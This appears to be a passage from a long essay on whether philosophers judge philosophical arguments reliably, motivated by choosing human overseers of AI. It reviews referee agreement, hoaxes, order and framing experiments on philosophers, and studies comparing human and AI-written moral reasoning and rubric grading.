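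Francis Herbert Bradley's *Appearance and Reality* (1893) had the opposite fate. Bradley argued that time, space and separate things are full of contradictions and that reality is a single harmonious whole, the Absolute. Russell later recalled the philosopher G. F. Stout saying that the book did as much as was humanly possible in its field. Russell also admired Bradley until he turned against him around 1898. In 1924 Bradley received the Order of Merit, one of Britain's highest honours. In 1936 Ayer quoted one of Bradley's sentences about the Absolute as an example of metaphysical nonsense, using the criterion that soon proved to have problems too. In 2009 only 4% of the philosophers surveyed favoured idealism about the external world, the broad family of views that includes Bradley's.

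Nobody has refuted Bradley as cleanly as Gettier refuted his target, and some scholars think Russell attacked a view that Bradley didn't hold. So it isn't clear that the early admirers misjudged the book and the later critics saw its flaws. Philosophers may simply have lost interest in it.

Opinion can also shift because of who is influential. In 1951 Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on facts about the world. The distinction was unpopular for decades, and Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of the philosophers surveyed accepted it. One of these majorities was wrong, though both included many able philosophers.

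A few famous episodes can't establish how often philosophers judge progress correctly. One kind of error is also almost entirely missing from the historical record, because an advance that nobody ever recognised wouldn't appear in it.

### Referees and hoaxes

Journal referees judge new work before it has a reputation, so their decisions are closer to an overseer's. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of how well referees agree, covering about 19,000 manuscripts from many fields. The average kappa was 0.17, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

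A kappa of 0.17 is low. If two referees each recommend accepting 20% of papers, the second would accept about 34% of the papers the first accepted, compared with 20% if they decided independently.

Machine-learning researchers do only slightly better. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

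Comparable figures for philosophy journals are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the sociologist Michèle Lamont, who interviewed members of American panels that award research funding across the humanities and social sciences. In *How Professors Think* (2009) she describes philosophy as a problem case. Panellists from other fields often found philosophers' proposals hard to assess, and some philosophers thought that only philosophers could assess them. This suggests that generalists may struggle to judge philosophical work, though the panellists' difficulty might have come as much from how philosophers write as from what they argue.

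Low agreement among referees makes a single referee's verdict weak evidence, even when the referee is an expert. The referees may still be skilled, since one may care most about originality and another about rigour, and both may be good at judging what they care about.

Reputation affects the verdict too. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published psychology papers by authors at prestigious institutions, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the same journals. Three journals noticed that the papers had already been published. Referees and editors rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Since the papers were essentially the same, the original referees may have been too kind or the new ones too harsh.

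Hoaxes test for the opposite mistake. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing in fashionable language that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. He then revealed that he had filled it with nonsense. The hoax is better evidence of the danger of publishing what one can't check than of how well philosophers judge philosophy, although people often cite it as proof that the humanities can't tell sense from nonsense. *Social Text* is not a philosophy journal, it did not use outside referees at the time, and no physicist reviewed the article. The editors trusted a physicist about physics, though they said afterwards that they had found the article somewhat hokey and had asked for changes, which Sokal refused to make.

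Two later hoaxes did reach philosophy journals. In 2015 *Badiou Studies*, a journal on the French philosopher Alain Badiou, published a deliberately meaningless paper by two philosophers using a false name. In 2018 James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian revealed that they had submitted 20 bogus papers to journals in gender studies and related fields. Journals had accepted seven, including one at the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*. But that paper defended a fairly coherent view about satire, and its argument isn't bad just because the hoaxers didn't believe it.

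None of these hoaxes had a proper comparison group. To measure how well referees tell good papers from bad ones, the hoaxers would have needed to send the same journals sincere papers of known quality, disguised in the same way, and compare the acceptance rates.

### What disagreement implies about judging

The surveys do give an upper limit on how often philosophers are right. In 2009, among respondents who chose one of the three main theories of right action, 38% chose the most popular one. If exactly one of the three is correct, at least 62% of these respondents chose wrongly. An overseer therefore shouldn't accept an AI's ethical theory just because a good philosopher finds it convincing.

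Disagreement among philosophers limits how reliable they can be about answers. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* separates two kinds of pessimism that people often confuse. The first is that the field as a whole has failed to converge on the big questions. The second is that the best explanation for this failure is that some or most individual philosophers are unreliable. The second claim matters more for choosing overseers, and a count of opinions isn't enough to establish it.

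Two people can judge an argument identically and still disagree about its conclusion. Suppose Anna thinks a theory is 80% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. They read an argument for it, and both decide that the argument is three times as likely to look this good if the theory is true as if it is false. Anna should now be about 92% confident and Ben 25%, so they still disagree about whether to accept the theory.

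But this explanation gets weaker the longer a debate goes on. After five independent arguments of the same strength, all pointing the same way, Ben should be 96% confident. If philosophers still disagree after a century of argument, then strong arguments are rare, or they exist on both sides, or philosophers judge the strength of the same arguments differently. Only the third possibility counts directly against their skill as judges. Chalmers's account of deniable premises supports the first, and a good judge would know that arguments with deniable premises are weak.

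Chalmers also notes that the ablest philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions as much as anyone else. This makes ordinary incompetence unlikely to be the whole explanation, and it means that hiring abler people won't by itself produce agreed answers. Chalmers thinks philosophers do better by a more modest standard, which he calls dialectical power. An argument has dialectical power if its premises have support that doesn't depend on its conclusion, so that it could move someone who hasn't yet taken a side. He says many philosophers can agree that an argument is good in this sense even when they reject its conclusion.

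The 2020 survey offers a little evidence on this. One question asked which argument for the existence of God is strongest, and atheists could answer it too. The most popular choice was the argument that the universe must have had a cause, with 21%, followed by the argument from apparent design, with 18%. Specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured these two arguments more than other philosophers did, but people could pick more than one, so the specialists may just have picked more. The low figures are not encouraging for Chalmers's claim, but ranking famous arguments that have all survived centuries of criticism is much harder than noticing a flaw in a new one.

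## Experiments on whether philosophers judge better than other people

The historical record can't separate good judgement from influence or fashion, but experiments can do a little better. Researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two stories, and see whether people's answers change. If philosophers' answers change less than other people's, their training may have protected them. Most of these experiments use moral dilemmas, and most have found little or no protection.

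### The order of the cases

These experiments usually use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing is worse. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect.

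In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table shows the share who rated Switch and Push the same, using figures Schwitzgebel (2011) published before the paper appeared.

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
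|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophy PhDs who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly. Those who read Switch first often accepted it and then still condemned Push. The differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in them suggests that expertise helps, even among the 91 people in the last row. Philosophers also did no better on cases about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl) or about harmful acts and omissions (taking a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one).

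Later in the questionnaire, participants compared using one person's death as a means of saving several with causing a death as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first said using the death as a means was worse, as the doctrine of double effect implies, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the order of the moral-luck cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%, and among the ethics PhDs it was 62% against 29%. The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' answers to this question.

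Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers are skilled less at applying stable principles than at finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. A commenter replied that finding principles that fit one's verdicts is the proper method of ethics. Even if so, the method can't correct a verdict that depends on which story came first. The philosophers do seem to have noticed that the principle was relevant to the cases, which is part of judging an argument. An overseer like this would be good at working out what an AI's examples imply, but might not notice how much they had been persuaded by the choice and order of those examples.

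Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood offered a more innocent explanation, that people may learn something from the first case and reasonably apply it to the second. Schwitzgebel (2015) thought experts were unlikely to learn much from such a brief experiment. He also pointed out that philosophers answered the question about the principle after reading all the cases.

### Asking philosophers to reflect

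The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

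Half the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, twice that of the other participants.

Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of participants who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

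Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order of the cases as the other academics, and reflection didn't reduce the effect in either group. The sample was large enough that Schwitzgebel and Cushman would probably have detected even a fairly small reduction. Reflection did lead people to draw more distinctions, since only 39% of those told to reflect rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest. But order still influenced which distinctions they drew.

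Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or a stable opinion about them, were no less influenced by the order of the cases. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the two cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when Push or Drop came first. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. There were only 99 specialists in this comparison, so their larger shift may be due to chance.

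Even so, a shift of that size would matter to an overseer. Suppose an AI's essay relies on the premise that pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. Changing the order in which the essay describes the cases would not change its logic. But if the specialists responded to the essay as they did to the questionnaire, about 74% would accept the premise when Switch came first and about 44% when it came second.

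The same study tested a well-known effect of wording. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless officials acted. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Others read the same choice described by how many people would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

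People who respond this way may not be irrational if they take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered this explanation, which comes from the psychologist David Mandel, but doubted it. If it were right, the wording should have affected responses to the second case each person read as much as the first, but the effect was smaller. Experts in such wording effects should also have known that the numbers were exact.

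The new study didn't reproduce one of the most striking results from 2012, that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. This time, 59% accepted it after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. But only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original and unfamiliar with the earlier research, which is too few for a fair comparison. There is therefore good evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes the principles they accept.

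### Imagining yourself in the case

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people's moral judgments depend on who has to act. In a story by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to spare the other nineteen if a visitor kills one. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was a man called Jim. Presumably, the visitor is obliged to shoot either in both versions or in neither.

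Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought they themselves would be obliged to shoot, and 53% thought Jim would be. The 62 philosophers showed the opposite pattern, as 36% thought they themselves would be obliged to and 9% thought Jim would be. In a second experiment, on a version of Switch, 89% of 49 philosophers thought they could permissibly throw the switch, but 64% thought a man called John could. In an earlier study, 65% of undergraduates thought they themselves could, and 90% thought John could.

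These samples are small. If about half of the 62 philosophers read each version of Williams's story, the result depends on roughly 11 people answering yes in one group and 3 in the other. It is also odd that training would reverse a bias. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested for this effect in a larger study and found no significant sign of it in philosophers or laypeople. They think it probably doesn't exist, and mention another failed replication. The 2013 result is therefore poor evidence that philosophers are biased.

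### The expertise defence

Experimental philosophers began by testing ordinary people, mostly students, and argued that intuitions about cases were too unreliable to support philosophical theories. The expertise defence is the reply that philosophers rely on trained judgement, which these experiments didn't test, just as untrained people's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians. Timothy Williamson defended this view in 2011, arguing that training may help philosophers notice which details of a case matter. He put the burden of proof on critics who used evidence about other people to discredit philosophers.

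In 2010 Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued that the burden of proof lay with those who claim that philosophers judge better than other people. Research on expertise suggests that people need the right kind of feedback to become experts, and Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophy provides it. Carlsmith's point that nobody can check ethical answers against later results supports their doubt.

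Philosophers get feedback from colleagues, but this may only teach them what their colleagues think. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) quotes researchers who studied students and suspect that most of the changes they observed came from students adopting their teachers' verdicts. Long experience doesn't reliably protect other professionals either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to the wording of the disease problem.

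The argument about feedback is weaker when philosophers assess reasoning. If someone wrongly claims that a conclusion follows from certain premises, a colleague can show them the mistake by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The two needn't agree about ethics to see it. So a philosopher might be an expert at spotting gaps in arguments but an amateur at deciding whether the moral premises are true. Philosophers get much poorer feedback on how important an objection is or how confident a reader should be, and an overseer has to judge both.

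The experiments on philosophers answer part of Williamson's challenge, because critics no longer have to generalise from students. They count most strongly against the idea that training makes philosophers immune to bias. In *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) distinguish this "immune experts" defence from an "informed experts" defence, which holds that philosophers can judge better because they know more, even if they remain biased. A doctor may be swayed by how a colleague describes a patient and still diagnose better than the patient's neighbour. Order effects can't refute the "informed experts" defence, but supporting it would require evidence that philosophers' extra knowledge leads to better verdicts.

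Horvath and Wiegmann found modest evidence that philosophers judge better than laypeople. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should do so, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending that mentioned the fisherman being killed.

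Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was smaller for philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Philosophers did better on two of the five scenarios, the shark story and a version of the disease problem. Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that only the advantage on the disease problem would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no advantage for philosophers on the same kind of problem. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the results differed by chance or because of the studies' participants or materials.

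Horvath and Wiegmann call their results "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. If philosophers do have such advantages, researchers would have to establish them one bias at a time.

### Rini's objection

Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015) that the 2012 and 2013 studies didn't give philosophers and laypeople the same task. The laypeople had to work out an answer to an unfamiliar problem, while the philosophers had probably taught the problem for years and could report what they already thought. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog, Rini imagines someone asking Peter Singer at a conference whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor. It would be strange if Singer asked for a moment to work it out.

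Philosophers who report an old opinion shouldn't be affected by the order of the questions, even if they were biased when they first formed it. Rini therefore thinks the results need explaining, and considers four possibilities:

- Some participants weren't really experts.
- They rushed and didn't recognise the cases.
- They recognised the cases but had never formed an opinion. When Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey allowed other answers, only about 48% of philosophers gave a plain verdict on the trolley problem.
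- They had opinions, but these changed from one occasion to the next.

Only the last explanation threatens the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers don't know that their opinions are unstable. Someone who knows they waver about the trolley problem can avoid basing a theory on their opinion of it. John Rawls proposed in 1951 that ethics should start from "considered judgments", which are confident and stable. On this view, philosophers might have the same intuitions as everyone else but be better at choosing which to use. Rini also cites a 2010 study by Jennifer Wright, in which laypeople were more confident about judgements that the order of the cases was less likely to affect.

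Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study partly to address an early version of this objection. When asked, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. The order in which the cases were presented affected these philosophers' judgments no less than the others'. Schwitzgebel infers that philosophers often can't tell whether their own views are stable.

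Rini replied that few people like to call their professional opinions unstable, so the answers may not mean much. But nearly half of the 77% of philosophers who said they were familiar with the issues did not claim a stable opinion, so any pressure to claim one can't have been overwhelming. Testing the same philosophers at different times, and concentrating on those who rely on the intuitions in their own work, as Rini proposed, would still give better evidence than a single questionnaire.

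She also emphasises that order affected only a minority. In the 2012 study, the largest gap in support for the doctrine among philosophers was 42 percentage points. She treats this as the share whose answers depended on order, but the true share could be higher, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out. A philosopher who resists this bias may be susceptible to another, so it would be rash to assume that the majority are free of bias.

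Another objection is that philosophers aren't especially good at quick verdicts on isolated cases. Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that expertise with thought experiments involves considering them in their theoretical context and alongside related cases. Philosophers also revise their first reactions after discussion, which a questionnaire leaves out. This is a fair description of how philosophers work, but it makes their expertise harder to test. The reflection condition in the 2015 experiment did at least encourage people to consider related cases, but it gave them only a minute or two, and philosophers may need a week and criticism from a colleague.

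### Judging arguments

These objections do a lot to protect the claim that philosophers are good at assessing arguments, mainly because nobody in the experiments on framing and order had to assess an argument. Participants rated actions, chose between programmes and said whether they accepted principles. A philosopher who changes her mind about Push might still reliably notice that an essay about it assumes what it sets out to prove.

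The protection is weaker when an argument depends on a verdict about a case, as many arguments in ethics do. A philosopher could correctly report that the conclusion follows and still give the essay a different overall grade if its examples came in a different order. An overseer who asks her for separate grades, like those for Singer's pond argument, should trust her grade for structure more.

Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* discusses a study that compared academic philosophers with psychology undergraduates. Participants rated the plausibility of sentences such as "Jack sees the problems behind him". "Sees" can mean "knows about" here, but the sentence seems odd because the word usually refers to eyesight. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this interference as the students. An argument that moves between two meanings of a word could mislead them in the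 same way, though rating a sentence is a different task from checking an argument.

Some direct evidence also favours philosophers. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed people about questions such as why prisoners return to crime. She asked them to support their explanations, think of objections and answer them. Philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than the comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. These tasks are closer to an overseer's job than judging trolley problems is. But Kuhn tested only a handful of philosophers, and her topics were social questions on which evidence exists.

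Larger studies have used the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Livengood and colleagues tested more than 4,000 people in 2010 and found that philosophers did better than others with a similar level of education. Reflective people may be more likely to study philosophy, so the result doesn't show that training improved their performance. This hardly matters for choosing overseers, since a company needs people who have the skill, however they got it.

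A tendency to double-check obvious answers would help an overseer facing a fluent but faulty essay. But the philosophers in the order experiments presumably had this tendency, and the order of the cases still affected their judgments. Also, anyone who becomes suspicious of their answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can verify it, while someone suspicious of their reaction to Push has no similar way to check it.

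The philosopher Nick Byrd reported in early work that some philosophers make errors on reasoning tests, and that those who do tend towards certain views. Byrd followed this up in 2022 with two studies of 1,299 people, including philosophers and laypeople. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, for example. But most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared after Byrd accounted for factors such as numeracy, personality and philosophical training. An overseer therefore has little basis for dismissing a philosophical view as the product of careless thinking.

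Philosophers are more confident about their analysis than about their verdicts. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found wide agreement that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. Respondents were more divided over whether philosophers also make better moral judgements, though most thought so. This pattern fits the experimental evidence fairly well, but philosophers have an interest in believing that their training is useful.

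New experiments may not settle the matter soon. According to Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers in July 2026 for a five-minute study. The study compares philosophers' answers with those of non-philosophers, but it again asks for intuitions about thought experiments.

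## How people judge AI-written philosophy and moral reasoning

Someone with unstable views about trolley problems might still judge an essay well. Researchers have tested this more directly by asking people to assess AI writing on philosophy and ethics. They mostly wanted to know how good the AI systems were, but their results are also evidence about the people judging them.

### Picking out Dennett's answers

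In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, on Daniel Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept four of the model's answers to each, without picking the best ones. Judges then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

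The last column of the table estimates how often judges recognised the right answer rather than guessing it. If they recognise a share *r* of the answers and guess the rest, they will be right *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) of the time.

| Judges | Correct | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 39% |
| 302 readers of philosophy blogs | 48% | 35% |
| 98 lay people | 24% | 5% |

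The researchers had predicted that the experts would get 80% right. On two questions, one about whether a robot could have beliefs and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than any other.

An interest in philosophy evidently helped a lot, but expertise on Dennett added little or nothing. However, the judges were trying to recognise an author rather than judge quality. An expert who mistakes a machine's answer for Dennett's may be right that it is a good answer of the kind Dennett would give. GPT-3 is also long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

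### A columnist against a model

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Their judges were people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions. Terwiesch and Meincke found no significant difference in how useful the judges thought GPT-4's and Appiah's advice was.

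Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, using the newer GPT-4o, 50 dilemmas and 900 people recruited online. Participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people in another study from the same research also slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

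The word "perceived" in the title matters because a judge who rates advice as morally correct is reporting agreement with it, and nobody has an answer key for the letters to Appiah. If the right advice is to end a friendship but most judges favour a gentle compromise, the adviser who recommends ending it will get the lower rating.

Style could also explain some of the preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated short explanations of why an act was right or wrong, without knowing that GPT-4 had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's explanations better than the human ones in almost every respect. After learning that a computer had written some, they could tell which ones more often than chance. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the high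 ratings to the model's language, and points out that the human explanations came from undergraduates.

Researchers can try to remove differences in style. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, which also compared GPT-4 with Appiah, gave the model one of his replies to imitate. Researchers could also have a model rewrite the human answers, but the model might repair a confusing argument in the process, and judges would then be rating the repaired version. Style and argument are often hard to separate in philosophy.

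### Philosophers' answers, judged by the public

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks: noticing which features of a case matter, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and identifying what else one would need to know. Six language models and a group of non-philosophers did these tasks for 12 cases from earlier research. Then 590 members of the public compared pairs of answers. The questions they were asked referred to whoever wrote each answer as a "participant", whether human or model.

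No model did significantly worse than the non-philosophers on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. But the cases were tidy, and the models might have seen them in training. A second experiment used 12 new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language, and added answers from professional philosophers. This time, 586 new judges rated three of the models significantly worse than non-philosophers at noticing what mattered.

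The researchers gave each author a score, β, relative to the non-philosophers, whom the author beats with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−β). On noticing what mattered, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so it went from winning about 53% of these comparisons to about 41%.

More surprisingly, the philosophers' answers did no better than the non-philosophers' on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at everyday moral problems, as Broad would have expected. Or they may be better in ways the public can't see. If Nguyen is right that morality is a cognitive island, the second explanation will be hard to rule out by asking the public.

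The way the answers were chosen may also have hidden any advantage the philosophers had. For each case, the researchers themselves picked the best of three philosophers' answers and the best of about five non-philosophers' answers. Non-philosophers therefore had more chances to produce a good answer, and a careless answer was unlikely to be selected.

The judges also often disagreed with each other. The reported figures imply that two randomly chosen judges picked the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. In the average comparison, 72% of judges chose the majority's favourite in the first experiment and 73% in the second. But with roughly nine to twelve judges per comparison, guessing would produce a majority of just over 60%, because random votes rarely split evenly. Such judgements can rank authors when averaged over hundreds of people, but one person's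 preference is weak evidence.

### A blind trial with trained judges

For a newer comparison, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 students, graduates and professors of philosophy in China as judges. The judges wrote questions they thought would best distinguish people from AI and designed the marking scheme. Each year for three years, 11 professors answered one question each and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The judges then marked the anonymous answers out of five.

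| Year | Model | Average for the model | Average for the professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model was ahead on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). But in interviews the judges had become more doubtful that AI could do real philosophy. One said that the model's answers never question the framework of the question, though an overseer worried about confused questions would want that most.

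The marks and the interviews may both be right. In the blind test, a judge read one finished answer. In an interview, a judge described attacking the model's argument for free will and watching it return to its original points or bring in an irrelevant theory, which nobody could have discovered from a single answer. If this explanation is correct, overseers should argue with a system before they decide how good its philosophy is.

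The study is too weak to establish that models now write better philosophy than professors. It had only 16 judges, and at least two were missing in each of 2024 and 2025. It also compared averages over different sets of questions, because each professor answered only one. Participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6, so the professors had little reason to produce their best work.

### Marking schemes written by philosophers

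A detailed rubric should make judges rely less on their impressions. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for the 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*. One dilemma is whether you should force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and a language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

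The written reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about combining moral considerations logically. Skill at mathematics or programming didn't predict a high score. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company, perhaps because the smaller ones wrote out more of their steps.

When two of the experts independently decided whether answers met each criterion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, far above the 0.17 typical of journal referees. But the experts had a much narrower job than referees do, because someone else had already decided what a good answer should contain.

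Chiu and colleagues also tested the rubrics on essays written by people. Experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, deliberately making some good, some mediocre and some bad, and the three levels' scores differed significantly. Other experts wrote good essays defending the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This is some evidence that a grader can assess moral reasoning without favouring a conclusion, at least on dilemmas where both sides are defensible.

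But if a philosopher's good essay gets little more than half marks, a low score doesn't show that a model reasons worse than a philosopher. A 500-word essay can hardly cover 20 or more separate points.

### Regrading the graders

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar objected that the benchmark had given people and models different tasks, because the philosophers wrote rubrics and the models wrote essays. They asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models captured 83% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

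So the models could identify many considerations that they left out of their essays. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, captured 81% even though its essays scored only 54%. Listing considerations may be easy for language models, or the automated check may be too generous. Either way, a high capture rate doesn't show that a model can weigh what it lists.

Zhu and Lazar then compared the wording of 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a philosopher's and a model's made the same or nearly the same point, scoring the same essay against both. The essays met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. The philosophers' versions often contained extra demands. For the dilemma about the meal, for instance, a model's criterion might require the essay to consider the friend's feelings, while a philosopher's might also require it to do so honestly and explain how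 those feelings affect the decision.

Under the generality rule in the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would contain and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar concluded that 44% of the philosophers' criteria (5,043 of 11,450) broke this rule. After they rewrote those criteria, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 points.

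If they are right, experts can agree about whether an essay meets a standard and still write standards that are too narrow. An ethicist who would approach the meal through the duties of friendship may make that a criterion, and an equally good answer based on kindness will lose marks. Having a second expert check each rubric didn't prevent this. An AI company that uses rubrics in training would therefore need people who can imagine good answers unlike their own, a skill closer to judging progress than to knowing ethics.

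But making a criterion more general usually makes it easier to meet, so the scores were bound to rise. Some of the demands that were removed may have separated good answers from adequate ones. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, a gap so small that the test is probably too easy. Regrading the experts' good, mediocre and bad essays with the new criteria would help show how much of the 18.4 points came from removing unfairness and how much from removing difficulty.

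### Models as referees

Models also did most of the judging in this reanalysis. GPT-5.4 decided which of the philosophers' criteria broke the rule and proposed new wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and a third model scored the essays. The 44% is therefore largely one model's opinion of the philosophers' work. Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of the three models they tried, though all three ranked the human rubrics last.

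To find matching criteria, they also used text similarity. A program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

**u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|).

The result is close to 1 for texts that a program represents as nearly alike, and Zhu and Lazar used 0.70 as the threshold for counting two texts as covering the same idea. But "you should tell your friend" and "you should not tell your friend" may count as very similar because they differ by one word, and two statements of the same moral point in different words may fall below the threshold. Zhu and Lazar recognised the problem and had a language model check the matches.

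Across the two methods combined, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers'. GPT-5.4 did the checking, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44. It may have written the most thorough rubrics, or it may more readily credit points phrased its own way. Many of the extra points were about how to write a good analysis. For example, the models' rubrics had 816 unique criteria about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 in the philosophers'.

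Model graders have similar weaknesses with machine-learning papers. In *PaperOrchestra* (2026), a model's judgements correlated fairly well with those of 11 researchers (0.65 for overall quality), but the model tended to favour visible structure, such as paragraphs labelled as problem, gap and solution. The researchers cared more about dense, useful content and a natural flow, which the model often marked down. Model graders could also mark down a philosophical essay that works slowly towards its point.

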